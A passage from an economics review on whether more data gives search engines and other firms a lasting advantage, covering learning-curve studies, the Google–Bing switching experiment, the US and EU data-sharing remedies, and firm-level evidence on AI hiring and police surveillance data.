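Suppose the leader always has nine times as much data as its rival. If quality grows with the logarithm of data, the quality gap stays constant as both firms collect more. If quality has a ceiling, the rival catches up as the leader nears it. If quality grows with the square root of data, the leader's quality is always three times the rival's, so the gap doubles whenever the rival's quality doubles.

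Returns diminish on all three curves. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) assumes that more data always helps and that returns eventually diminish, but the gap between a leader and a newcomer could close or widen under those assumptions. Nearly all studies find diminishing returns, and that finding alone does not show that a newcomer can catch up.

The table also assumes that both firms' useful data keeps growing. If old data loses its value as fast as new data arrives, as it eventually does in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, each firm stops at some row and the gap between them remains constant.

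### Billions of searches on two engines

The largest set of logs comes from a web browser that recorded activity on two big commercial search engines, covering more than 200 billion searches on one and more than 300 billion on the other. He, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Effects in Web Search*, used a year of these records. For each query on each day of the last nine months of that year, they compared the click-through rate with the query's number of past clicks. Queries with more past clicks had higher click-through rates on both engines, and the rate rose with the square root of the logarithm of past clicks.

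This curve has no ceiling, but it rises more slowly than a logarithm. Going from 1,000 clicks to 10,000 adds about two thirds as much as going from 10 to 100. If a leader kept nine times as much data as its rival, its advantage would shrink slowly as both collected more, and would be about a quarter smaller when the rival had 10,000 clicks than when it had 100.

However, the curve compares different queries, and popular ones may be easier. Someone who types "facebook" almost certainly wants one particular page, which a search engine can find without any click data. He and colleagues therefore followed individual queries as they went from rare to moderately popular. Each had fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months and between 1,000 and 2,000 over the whole year. About 8,000 queries on one engine and 10,000 on the other qualified.

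The click-through rate on these queries started at about 67% on one engine and 71% on the other. On both, it rose by about 2 percentage points over the first 1,000 clicks, with a margin of error of about 1 point. By that estimate, an engine with 900 clicks on such a query would lead one with 100 clicks by about 1.7 points.

The comparison across all queries had shown a rise roughly ten times as large. He and colleagues think most of that difference comes from easier queries, because learning seemed to slow after about 1,000 clicks. They are probably right, but their test of new queries stops at 1,000 clicks, so it does not directly measure how much an engine learns from the next million clicks.

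The improvement probably did not come from people publishing better pages on these topics during the year, because about 98% of clicks went to pages that the engine already knew, and this share stayed constant as clicks accumulated. On the one engine where He and colleagues could see the position of each click, the best pages had moved up the list.

The 4-point difference between the engines at the start is weak evidence of which was better. People choose their search engine, and one engine's users may ask easier questions or phrase them more skilfully than the other's. The browser also recorded nearly all queries on one engine but a much smaller share on the other, so 1,000 recorded clicks on the second may represent far more actual clicks.

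Whether 2 or 3 points is a lot depends on how well a newcomer would do without any data. Both engines had click-through rates of around 70% on rare queries. If a newcomer could reach 60% with its algorithm alone, 2 or 3 points would be 20–30% of the range over which the firms compete. He and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. They conclude that a major improvement in algorithms could outweigh the larger firm's advantage, but also that both engines are "data starved" on perhaps half of all distinct queries, which make up 15% of searches. Five of the six authors worked at Microsoft, which stands to gain if regulators believe that scale matters, because its search engine, Bing, is much smaller than Google.

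### Learning from similar queries

A search engine may have a lot of relevant data even for a query it has never received. When someone first searched for "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant", as far as He and colleagues could tell, both engines gave excellent results because they had already learned from searches about Pasadena, Ethiopian food and restaurants.

To measure this, the researchers grouped web pages that people had reached from similar queries, then linked each query to the groups its users clicked on. They found that 1.1 billion seemingly distinct queries expressed only about 118 million different intentions. With clicks on the query itself held constant, 1,000 more views of related queries were associated with a click-through rate about 2 points higher, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be close to zero.

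These links help both small and large engines, so rare queries are less of an obstacle to a newcomer than they seem. But an engine needs data to find the links. When He and colleagues artificially limited the data they used, the number of links fell dramatically.

### People the engine already knows

Yahoo search logs suggest that a search engine learns more efficiently across users when it has data on each of them, according to Schäfer and Sapi's *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023). For example, a person who often reads about wildlife might search for "jaguar" and click on the page about the animal. An engine with this person's history learns what wildlife enthusiasts want from the query, while an engine without it learns only that somebody wanted the animal.

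An earlier draft of the study, *Data Network Effects* (Schaefer and Sapi, 2019), describes data on 80 million searches by 29 million users for about 67,000 different queries, from 1 July to 1 August 2010. The researchers counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result that wasn't an advertisement. Someone who returned to the list and tried another link had presumably not found what they wanted. The measure is imperfect because a search also counts as successful if the user clicked the top result and gave up.

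Schaefer and Sapi then compared the success rate of each query's first 100 searches of the month with that of its last 100. Among queries that started with a 25% success rate and had 10,000 searches that month, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points if the users had long histories with Yahoo and by about 4.8 points if they had short ones. The data covered only one month, so the researchers judged the length of a history by how often a query's users searched in that month. The "long" group averaged 4.8 searches per user and the "short" group 2.8.

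People who use a search engine a lot may also ask easier questions. Schaefer and Sapi answer this objection with a formula for the learning curve:

quality = 1 − (1 − μ)^(S^δ)

Here S is the number of past searches for the query, μ measures how easy the query is, and δ sets how fast the engine learns. Longer user histories raise δ. With μ at 0.05, an engine's quality after 100 searches is 40% if δ is 0.5 and 56% if δ is 0.6. After 10,000 searches, it is above 99% in both cases.

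If heavy users' queries were merely easier, their lead in quality would shrink as searches accumulated, because quality approaches the same maximum for every query. In the Yahoo logs, the lead grew with the number of searches. Without faster learning, the difference in easiness would have to grow with a query's popularity, which Schaefer and Sapi find implausible. This argument holds only if the shared maximum exists. If it does, the advantage a firm gets from longer histories fades on the most popular queries, where every engine eventually has enough data.

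While a search engine is still learning, longer user histories may help it improve faster than an equally efficient rival with the same number of users, according to *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2020). A firm could get longer histories by running several services or by merging with a company that has many of the same customers. For the same reason, Schäfer and Sapi doubt that letting people take their data to a new search engine would help it much unless most of those who switched brought their data.

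The gains from personal data can be modest. The personalised search system in *Search Personalization Using Machine Learning* (Yoganarasimhan, 2024) raised clicks on the top result by 3.5% over the baseline.

### More weeks or more products

For Amazon, which has to forecast how much of each product it will sell, data grows in two ways. It can sell more products, or it can sell the same products for longer. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, tested both with Amazon's own retail sales records. Statistical theory suggests that the relative forecast error should fall in line with

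1/√N + 1/√T

where N is the number of products and T the number of time periods for which a product has been on sale. With 25 of each, this comes to 0.4. Raising T to 100 cuts it to 0.3, and raising N to 100 as well cuts it to 0.2.

In Amazon's records, forecasts improved as a product's sales history (T) grew longer, but adding products made almost no difference. A retailer with a million products therefore seems to forecast the sales of any one of them little better than a retailer with a thousand. In search, by contrast, He and colleagues found that data from related queries helped. The results probably differ because a search for restaurants in Pasadena reveals more about other searches there than one product's sales reveal about another's.

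A head start in time also erodes more easily than a lead in customers. Suppose Amazon has sold a product for 104 weeks and a rival has sold it for 52. The second term in the formula is 0.098 for Amazon and 0.139 for the rival. Nine years later, after 572 and 520 weeks, the terms are 0.042 and 0.044. Amazon is still 52 weeks ahead, but it now has only 10% more data instead of twice as much. A fixed head start is therefore worth less every year, even on the square-root curve, where a ninefold lead keeps growing in value.

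Amazon also sells more units of each product than a small retailer does, and neither N nor T measures that. The results therefore don't show whether having more customers per product improves forecasts.

### Search engines that kept less

In April 2008, an advisory group on data protection asked search engines operating in Europe to keep their logs for less time. Yahoo and Microsoft did so, and *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) uses these changes as a natural experiment. Yahoo later reversed its decision, saying it needed more data to personalise its services and keep up with competitors.

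Chiou and Tucker used records of where British users went after leaving Yahoo, Bing and Google. If someone leaves a results page for another search site, or searches again on the same one, the first search probably failed. The researchers compared the engine that changed its policy with the engines that didn't, before and after each change. The table shows the estimated change in the share of visits going to each search site, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

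| Change in how long the engine kept data | Two-month window | Six-month window |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, December 2008: 13 months to 3 | −0.01 (0.12) | −0.17 (0.23) |
| Bing, January 2010: 18 months to 6 | −0.05 (0.04) | −0.05 (0.14) |
| Yahoo, April 2011: 3 months to 18 | 0.01 (0.12) | 0.07 (0.10) |

A rise means more repeated searches and so worse results. If old data were valuable, the estimates in the first two rows would be positive and the third negative. All three have the opposite sign, and none is distinguishable from zero.

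The evidence is stronger for Bing than for Yahoo. The average search site received 0.85% of outgoing visits, and the two-month estimate for Bing rules out a rise of more than about 0.03 percentage points. The corresponding estimate for Yahoo's 2008 change is so imprecise that repeated searches might have risen by a quarter without the study detecting it.

The policies were also milder than deleting old data. Yahoo anonymised its records after three months, and Microsoft removed the IP address attached to each search after six. The engines could apparently keep their click counts, the kind of data that Cliqz lost in its experiment. Chiou and Tucker's results therefore suggest that an engine gains little from knowing what a particular person searched for many months ago. They are much weaker evidence about the value of old clicks combined across all users.

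Recent personal data may matter more than older data. In the German news experiment, Claussen and colleagues found that the algorithm's performance quickly deteriorated when the outlet stopped updating its data on readers. A learning curve estimated from logs can miss this effect if it uses a simple count of past clicks, which gives last week's click the same weight as last year's. Popular queries have more clicks and also fresher ones, so part of the apparent benefit of more data may come from newer data.

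Chiou and Tucker point out that their evidence comes from the smaller engines, because Google didn't change its policy. The study had no outside funding, although Google had funded other research by Tucker.

### Rare queries behind the averages

Averages can make a data lead look smaller than it is for some customers. In the Cliqz experiment, extra data helped most with rare queries and little with common ones, so a rival may have to compete on rare queries to win customers.

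The curve with a ceiling shows how this works. Suppose that the leader again has nine times the rival's clicks, and that the rival has seen one query 10,000 times, another 100 times and a third only once:

| Rival's clicks on the query | Rival's quality | Leader's quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Averaged over all searches, the gap is only about 0.25, because almost every search is for the common query. On the middle query, the leader's results are nearly twice as good. The gap is smaller on the rarest query, where neither engine has learned much.

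If both engines then collect a hundred times as much data, the leader's advantage shifts to rarer queries, with the gap falling to 0.2 on the middle query and rising to 8 on the rarest. If there were always rarer queries, and each band of rarity brought in as many searches as the one before, the overall gap would never close. Overall quality would then grow roughly logarithmically with data, even though quality on each query has a ceiling.

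How far this process can go depends on how many queries are rare. Google estimated in 2007 that 20–25% of the queries it saw each day had not appeared in the previous month, which suggests a very long tail of rare queries. But a search engine can also learn from similar queries. When He and colleagues included related searches, only about 10% of queries had fewer than 1,000 relevant observations, and 18% had fewer than 10,000. Even an engine with 1% of the market handles billions of searches a year, so it can collect much of this data itself.

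Rare queries make up a small share of searches on a large engine, but most people type some of them. The argument that engines compete mainly on rare queries, and that averages hide this, therefore assumes that a few bad results on such queries are enough to make someone switch engines or stop them from trying a smaller one. Click-through rates cannot test this assumption because they come from people who have already chosen an engine. Allcott and colleagues combined an estimate from Bing's logs with evidence on how people choose between Google and Bing.

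## Google and Bing: whether more data would move market share

Google's lead in data protects its market share only if the data improves its results and people choose a search engine for its results. Allcott and colleagues tested both conditions, using an experiment on Google and Bing users and an analysis of Bing's search logs. They estimate that if Bing had Google's click data, its results would improve slightly and its market share would barely change. Judge Mehta found in August 2024 that Google harmed competition partly by keeping such data from its rivals, and he and the European Commission have since ordered Google to share it.

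### Paying people to try Bing

In the spring of 2024, Allcott and his team recruited 2,354 American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel. Each of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and about 96% did most of their searching on Google. The researchers assigned the Google users at random to a control group or to one of three treatments:

- They asked some people which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it.
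- They offered others $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose a default.
- They offered a third group $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone.

The results cover the 1,461 people who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months.

When Google users had to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. Among the few Bing users in the study, 14% switched to Google, so requiring everyone to choose might slightly increase Google's number of users.

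Paying people to use Bing had a much larger effect. During the two paid weeks, Bing's share was 31% among people offered $1, 64% among those offered $10 and 74% among those offered $25. Many people therefore don't care much which engine they use, but about a quarter would not switch to Bing even for $25.

Of those who switched for $10, 33% kept Bing when the payments ended and they had to choose again. Including people who turned the money down, Bing had 22% of the paid groups' searches at the end of the study, compared with 2.5% in the group that only had to choose. The offer of payment to try Bing was the only difference between them. Of those who stayed with Bing and answered a later survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

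Some people also kept the default because they forgot to change it. Two months after the two-day trial, 46% of those who had completed it were still using Bing. When asked why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

### Turning Bing's results upside down

The researchers also tested how much the quality of results affects people's choice of search engine. For half of the Google users offered $10, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results without their knowledge, so the link Bing had ranked last came first.

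The change made Bing much worse. The share of searches in which people clicked the top link fell by 15.3 percentage points, from about 24%. Trying Bing still improved people's opinion of it, but by 70% less than when the results were in the right order.

Yet Bing's market share after the trial was only 3.4 points lower among people who had seen the reversed results. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true loss could be as large as 9 points or as small as zero. Allcott and his colleagues conclude that people respond at most moderately to the relevance of results.

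The detailed figures are noisy. The researchers also blocked Bing's ads for half of the people in this part of the study. Among Chrome users who still saw ads, Bing's share after the trial was 20.6% with normal results and 15.8% with reversed ones. Among those without ads, it was 14.6% with normal results and 16.9% with reversed ones. Worse results are unlikely to attract users, so the second comparison probably reflects chance. When the researchers reweighted their sample to resemble American computer users, the estimate also implied that people valued Bing slightly more with reversed results. The experiment is good evidence that trying Bing changes people's opinion of it, but much weaker evidence on how much the quality of its results matters.

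### How much Google's data would help Bing

To estimate what Bing would gain from more data, the researchers tracked 43,991 queries that Bing had no record of from the previous year. They followed these queries for a year, through about 12 million searches, and measured how often people clicked the top result.

Clicks can rise or fall for reasons other than what Bing has learned. Someone who looks up a news event on the first day may want to read about it, while someone who looks it up a month later may only want to check the date. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in click-through that came from Bing putting a different page at the top. This assumes that more data on a query affects clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and in what order.

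Their learning curve is

click-through rate = α + β (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here n is the number of earlier searches for the query, α is 0.181, β is 0.0056 and θ is 0.946. If θ were 1, the curve would be logarithmic and every doubling of data would add the same amount. With these values, each doubling adds about half a percentage point, and somewhat more for popular queries.

Allcott and his colleagues assumed Google had 4.28 times as much data as Bing. They estimated that having that much data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. In a version that let Bing learn from similar queries, the gain was 1.5 percentage points instead of 1.3.

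A fixed number of extra searches helps rare queries far more than common ones. The curve gives these gains from 1,000 more searches:

| Searches Bing already has for the query | Gain in click-through rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 |

Rare queries make up enough of all searches for this to matter. Over twelve months, 38.7% of searches on Bing were for queries that people had typed fewer than 100 times.

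### What happens to market share

Google's data would therefore improve Bing by 1.3 points on a measure that fell by 15.3 points when the researchers reversed the order of the search results. If people respond in proportion, Bing would gain about 0.3 points of market share among people who have tried it. It would gain about 0.8 points under the strongest response consistent with the experiment. Bing would gain nothing among Google users who never try it, because they would not know that it had improved.

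The researchers also modeled how people choose between the two engines and used the model to simulate several policies. The simulations include the data feedback loop, so Bing's results improve as its share grows. Consumer surplus is the value users get, in dollars per person per year, compared with today.

| Simulated change | Bing's share | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | – |
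| Google shares its data | 11.1% | +$0.01 |
| Chrome asks users to choose a search engine | 12.4% | +$0.07 |
| Users know Bing's quality, pay attention and switch freely | 24.3% | +$5.92 |
| The same, and Google shares its data | 24.4% | +$5.94 |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 25.8% | +$0.06 |

Removing the obstacles to switching more than doubles Bing's share. Sharing Google's data has almost no effect, with or without those obstacles. Even with the strongest response to quality that the experiment allows, Google's share falls by only half a point when users know both engines and Google shares its data. Data sharing alone does not reduce it.

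The feedback loop is also very weak in the simulations. If a policy wins Bing 100 users, the data from those users attracts about one more.

Most of the $5.92 goes to people who use Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default but many users prefer Google. Making Bing the default everywhere would similarly harm users because, by the study's estimate, about a third of people never reconsider their search engine, and many of them strongly prefer Google.

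In the model, Google's default position on Chrome matters mainly because it keeps people from trying Bing. A choice screen does little about this because people still have to judge an engine they have never used. This is consistent with research by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, cited by Allcott and his colleagues, which found that the choice screen Google added to Android devices in the EU had only a small effect on market shares.

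### Caveats and interests

Allcott and his colleagues call their work on data "more speculative" than the rest of the study. They base it on new queries, few of which ever become very popular, so they have to extrapolate the curve to common ones. The experiment covers only desktop browsers, and switching may be harder on phones. The participants were younger, better educated and more likely to be white than American adults in general. They were also willing to install an extension for money, so they may have been unusually willing to switch search engines for a payment.

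The model also leaves out Google's possible responses to data sharing, such as changing its interface to protect its advantage, which would probably make sharing less effective. It also omits word of mouth about a better Bing, which would make sharing more effective. In an earlier version of the study by Allcott and colleagues, from January 2025, Bing's share without obstacles was estimated at 26% instead of 24%, but the conclusion on data was the same.

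Microsoft supplied the Bing logs, and three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has done litigation consulting for Google and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. In the court case, the government can use the evidence on defaults, and Google can use the evidence on data.

### What the court found about scale

In his August 2024 opinion in *United States v. Google*, Judge Mehta wrote that Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Thirteen months of Google's user data is equivalent to more than 17 years of Bing's. The opinion also cites a comparison of 3.7 million distinct phrases typed into the two engines, of which 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

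Google's contracts with Apple, phone makers and others made it the default search engine for about half of American searches. Mehta found that the contracts harmed competition by shutting rivals out of a large part of the market, denying them the data they needed to compete and reducing their incentive to invest.

The government only had to show that Google's conduct reasonably appeared capable of contributing significantly to keeping its monopoly, so the judge did not have to estimate how many users a rival would have gained with more data. The experiment does not contradict his finding, because data could have helped Google stay dominant even if sharing it now would lead few people to switch search engines.

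### Why the two reach different conclusions

Part of the difference comes from how much data each assumes Google has. The judge's comparison of 13 months with 17 years implies that Google has about 16 times as much data as Bing, while the study uses a ratio of 4.28. With 16 times as much, the study's curve predicts that Bing's click-through rate would rise by 2.5 points instead of 1.3. That is still small compared with the 15.3 points Bing lost when its results were reversed.

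Bing could also gain more on rare queries than the study's average suggests. The study's calculation assumes that Google has 4.28 searches for every one of Bing's, whatever the query. If Bing has seen a query once, it would gain less than a point from Google's roughly four searches. But Google may have seen that query 50 times, and data from those searches would add about 2.4 points. A larger gain on rare queries would fit the Cliqz experiment, where losing data did the most harm to rare queries.

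Few of Google's rare queries reach Bing, so Bing has little data on the rare searches that Google's users would bring if they switched. People who switched in the experiment used Bing for two weeks, and a third of them chose to stay. Poor results on rare queries therefore don't seem to drive most people back to Google straight away, but the extension did not record what people searched for, so the researchers could not check whether a few bad results made others leave.

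Bing is also an unusual rival because it belongs to one of the world's richest companies and already has a lot of data. On the study's curve, a search engine with a hundredth of Bing's data would have a click-through rate of about 20.0%, and access to Google's data would raise it by 4.8 percentage points, nearly four times Bing's gain. The curve is less reliable that far from Bing's scale. The simulations cover only Google and Bing, so they don't show how data sharing would affect a smaller engine or a newcomer.

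The biggest difference is over investment. The simulations let Bing's results improve with more data but hold everything else about both companies fixed. Mehta also considered whether anyone would spend billions on a search engine that could not get enough queries to learn from. A company with access to Google's data might hire more engineers, build a better index or enter a market it would otherwise have avoided. This is close to the mechanism in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, where data sharing helps because it gives both firms a reason to keep investing. A two-month experiment cannot measure this effect on investment, and the court did not quantify it.

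Google's tests suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. The study cites this as further evidence that users respond weakly to quality, while Mehta treated it as a sign of monopoly power, because a company with strong rivals would expect to lose customers if its product got worse. Both interpretations may be right. If people stay with Google regardless of quality, a better rival will struggle to win them, and Google has less reason to improve.

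### The American order and the appeal

In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to share with qualified competitors some data from its web index and some records of how users interact with its results. The order does not cover advertising data. He banned exclusive contracts for default positions, but let Google keep paying for defaults and did not make it sell its Chrome browser.

Both sides appealed. In July 2026, the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and other partners (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). State enforcers argue that otherwise Google can use the profits of its illegal conduct to buy future defaults (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it won by competing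 on the merits and that doing so never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google accuses the enforcers of demanding more than the judge intended.

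The experiment supports the states on one point. In the simulations, changing who gets the default position moves far more users than sharing data does. But the experiment suggests that banning the payments could hurt consumers if Bing took over the defaults and people who prefer Google never switched back.

In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) criticises the court for leaving Google with its most powerful weapons after finding that it broke the law. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed a brief supporting the government.

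### What Europe requires

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, requires Google to give other search engines access to its data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, on fair terms and in anonymous form. Google has had to comply since March 2024, but its first offer attracted almost no takers. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the offer left out 90–100% of distinct queries and excluded AI chatbots.

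On 16 July 2026, the Commission adopted binding rules on how Google must share the data. Google has to start in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The rules cover who can have the data, what it contains and what recipients may do with it:

- A recipient must offer a search service in the EU with at least 50,000 monthly users. It must also have run the service there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million.
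- AI chatbots qualify if they can search the web. They can use the data to find better and more recent pages for their answers.
- No recipient can use the data to train general-purpose AI models, improve its advertising or systematically copy Google's results.
- Each recipient can have the data for up to five years, and each record must be at least seven days old when Google shares it.
- Google can charge the extra cost of providing the data plus a reasonable return on the capital this requires, with a higher margin only in exceptional cases.

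Recipients must also pass an independent audit before they receive any data and at least once a year afterwards. They will get daily records that include the user's region, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) called the draft rules an important first step, but wanted the Commission to clarify what Google must share and how it should anonymise the data.

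Privacy makes sharing search data difficult because the most useful queries are often the ones most likely to identify someone. Google must remove unusually long queries and those with rare terms, such as full names, street addresses and passwords. It must also put every user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language.

The filter mainly targets rare words, so a rare query made of common words may get through. "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant" would probably get through, while a search for a little-known person by name would not. Recipients may therefore get much, but not all, of the data that helps with unusual queries.

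Google's rivals will not get anyone's search history, because Google must break the link between each user's queries before sharing them. If Schäfer and Sapi are right that long user histories help a search engine learn faster, Google will keep that advantage.

### What the orders could reveal

The European order will give search engines far more data without first giving them more users, so it could be used to test whether more data improves quality. An engine could measure how its click-through rate changes after it starts using the data, both for queries that the filter lets through and for similar ones that it removes. If results improved only for the queries let through, the data would be the likely reason. Engines will probably also start at different times, so researchers could compare those that have the data with those still waiting for it.

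The order could also show whether smaller companies gain more than Bing, as the study's curve predicts, and whether access to data leads them to invest more. The five-year limit on access may show how long the data stays useful. If an engine's results get worse soon after its access ends, old clicks lose their value quickly. If they don't, the company has probably used the data to make lasting improvements, such as a better algorithm.

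If Google's market share doesn't move, it will be hard to tell why from market shares alone. The data may not have improved rivals' results, the privacy filter may have removed the useful part, or the results may have improved without people noticing. Click-through rates could separate the last explanation from the other two, but only if the companies receiving the data publish them or let researchers see them.

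If Google's share falls, data may not be the cause. From July 2027, Google must also let rival AI assistants work more closely with Android phones, so more Europeans may try an alternative for reasons unrelated to search data. In the United States, the appeals court could change the rules on default payments while Google is sharing data there. Researchers would then have to separate the effect of better results from the effect of more people trying a rival, as Allcott and his colleagues did by paying people to use Bing.

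## Company statistics: whether data-rich firms grow faster

Search is one industry with one dominant firm, but the 2019 model applies to firms in general. It predicts that data makes large firms larger, and that a small firm that collects data more efficiently can still overtake them. Both predictions could be tested on records of thousands of companies, but companies publish their sales and not how much data they have. Economists have therefore used substitutes, such as the number of AI specialists a firm employs or the number of police cameras in the city that hired it.

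### Counting AI workers

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured the share of each American listed company's workers who specialised in AI. They used 180 million job advertisements to work out how closely each of about 15,000 skills was tied to AI. For example, 90% of the advertisements that asked for TensorFlow, a programming tool for machine learning, also mentioned a core AI skill, compared with 0.3% of those that asked for Microsoft Office. They then searched the job histories of 535 million people for the skills most closely tied to AI to identify each firm's specialists.

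The main results cover 1,052 firms outside the technology sector, because the researchers wanted to study companies that use AI rather than invent it. They compared firms by how much their share of AI workers rose between 2010 and 2018. A rise one standard deviation larger, a typical difference between firms, was associated with 19.5% more growth in sales, 18.1% more in employment and 22.3% more in market value. The researchers adjusted for the firms' size, age, cash, industry and location in 2010.

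The growth came from new products. Firms that hired more AI workers registered about 13% more trademarks and 23% more product patents. Their costs rose in line with their sales, and neither sales per worker nor patents on production methods changed. This fits the 2019 model, in which firms with better data rent more capital, so sales and capital grow together.

The gains went to firms that were already fairly large. Babina and colleagues divided the firms in each sector into three equal groups by their number of employees in 2010, and estimated the extra growth that went with the same rise in AI workers:

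| Size in 2010 | Sales | Employment | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | −0.1% | −2.1% | 0.8% |
| Middle third | 18.3% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Largest third | 20.4% | 18.2% | 24.2% |

The smallest firms gained almost nothing. The middle group did nearly as well as the largest, and the margins of error are too wide to separate the two. This looks more like a threshold than an advantage that keeps growing with size. The 2019 simulation produced a similar pattern, although its smallest firms were much smaller than most listed companies.

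### Did the hiring cause the growth?

Firms that invested in AI had not been growing faster than others beforehand, and their sales pulled ahead only two or three years after they hired AI specialists. This is some evidence that expected growth was not the reason for the hiring, though larger firms and firms with more cash did hire more specialists.

Babina and colleagues also used companies' long-standing recruiting ties to universities to estimate the effect of AI hiring. Companies tend to hire from the same few universities year after year, and some of these universities were strong in AI research long before businesses took an interest in it. Companies that already recruited there could find AI graduates more easily in the 2010s, but they had not grown faster before 2010. When the researchers used only the differences in AI hiring that these old ties predict, the extra sales growth was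 32%. That estimate is imprecise and not reliably different from the original 19.5%, but it makes expected growth less likely to be the whole explanation.

But the university connections gave firms more AI workers, not more data. The study attributes the weak results for small firms to their lack of data, but large firms can also afford to develop more products and have more ways to sell them. The AI specialists often did not work on customer data. For example, Moderna used AI algorithms to help design a COVID-19 vaccine, and Caterpillar used AI to make its machinery safer.

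Other measures of AI use give different patterns. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, recorded when firms installed AI products and found that these firms later patented more. The effect was not concentrated among larger firms. This doesn't directly contradict the table, because a small firm might invent as much as a large one and still struggle to turn its inventions into sales. Morse and Nain (2026) studied firms that build AI into their own inventions and found that they grew through better production methods as well as new products.

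### Why industries became more concentrated

Industries that hired more AI workers also became more concentrated. Babina and colleagues found across 275 industries that a one-standard-deviation larger increase in the share of AI workers was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point increase in the largest listed firm's market share. That estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. Total sales in these industries grew, so the firms investing in AI did not simply take business from their rivals.

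The researchers don't claim that AI caused the concentration, because industries that adopted AI quickly may differ in other ways. Mergers and high fixed costs can also concentrate an industry, and so can data other than customer data. *Big data helps large firms grow even bigger* (Vereckey, 2018) describes research on the data that investors use. Large, old companies have published more earnings statements and sales figures, which helps investors judge their risk. If this makes investors more willing to finance them, large companies can grow faster without learning anything from their customers.

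### Police data for Chinese AI firms

The ideal test of data's value would give data to some firms at random and compare them with the rest. Contracts between Chinese police forces and facial-recognition companies come closest. Facial-recognition programs need images of many faces from many angles, which the police have from street cameras. A company that works for the police gets access to this footage and can use what its algorithms learn in commercial products, such as software that follows shoppers around a store.

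Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them with government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. They called a firm's first police contract data-rich if it came from a prefecture, an area usually centred on a city, with more new surveillance cameras per person than the median contract's, and data-scarce otherwise. They then counted the software products that each firm registered with the government before and after the contract. The table shows how many more commercial products firms had released than just before the contract, with changes common to the whole industry removed:

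| Time since first police contract | Data-scarce contract | Further increase with a data-rich contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 |

The extra 1.9 products after three years equal about 20% of what these firms had released before their contracts, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. Firms with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government customers, so they did not make more commercial software by making less for the police.

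This design avoids the main problem with most company statistics: successful firms have more customers and therefore more data. Here the data came from cameras the police had installed, regardless of the firm's commercial success. Both groups of firms also won police contracts, so both got money, experience and official contacts. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of the extra footage better than a comparison with firms that had no contract.

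But the contracts were not assigned at random. Firms that won data-rich ones were older on average, had nearly twice as much capital and had already released more software. These contracts also attracted more bidders and lower bids, as one would expect if firms valued the data. Still, in the two years before the contract, the firms that would get more data were not pulling ahead of the others. The result also held when the researchers accounted for firms' earlier output and finances, the size of the contract and the wealth of the area, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai.

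Beraja and colleagues did not observe the footage, so they had to assume that more cameras meant more useful data for the contractor. They also counted products, not customers or profits. Their study is good evidence that data helps firms develop products, but it does not show that these were better than rivals' products or won market share.

It does show that data collected for one kind of customer can help a firm serve another, as in Prüfer and Schottmüller's account of connected markets. When the researchers split firms by age, capital, outside funding and past software output, the extra data helped weaker and stronger firms by similar amounts. The weaker firms started with fewer products, so their proportional gain was probably larger. In the American results, by contrast, small firms gained nothing from AI workers. This may be because the Chinese firms received data with their contracts,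 while a small American firm that hires an AI specialist may have little data for that person to use.

### Market shares in booms and recessions

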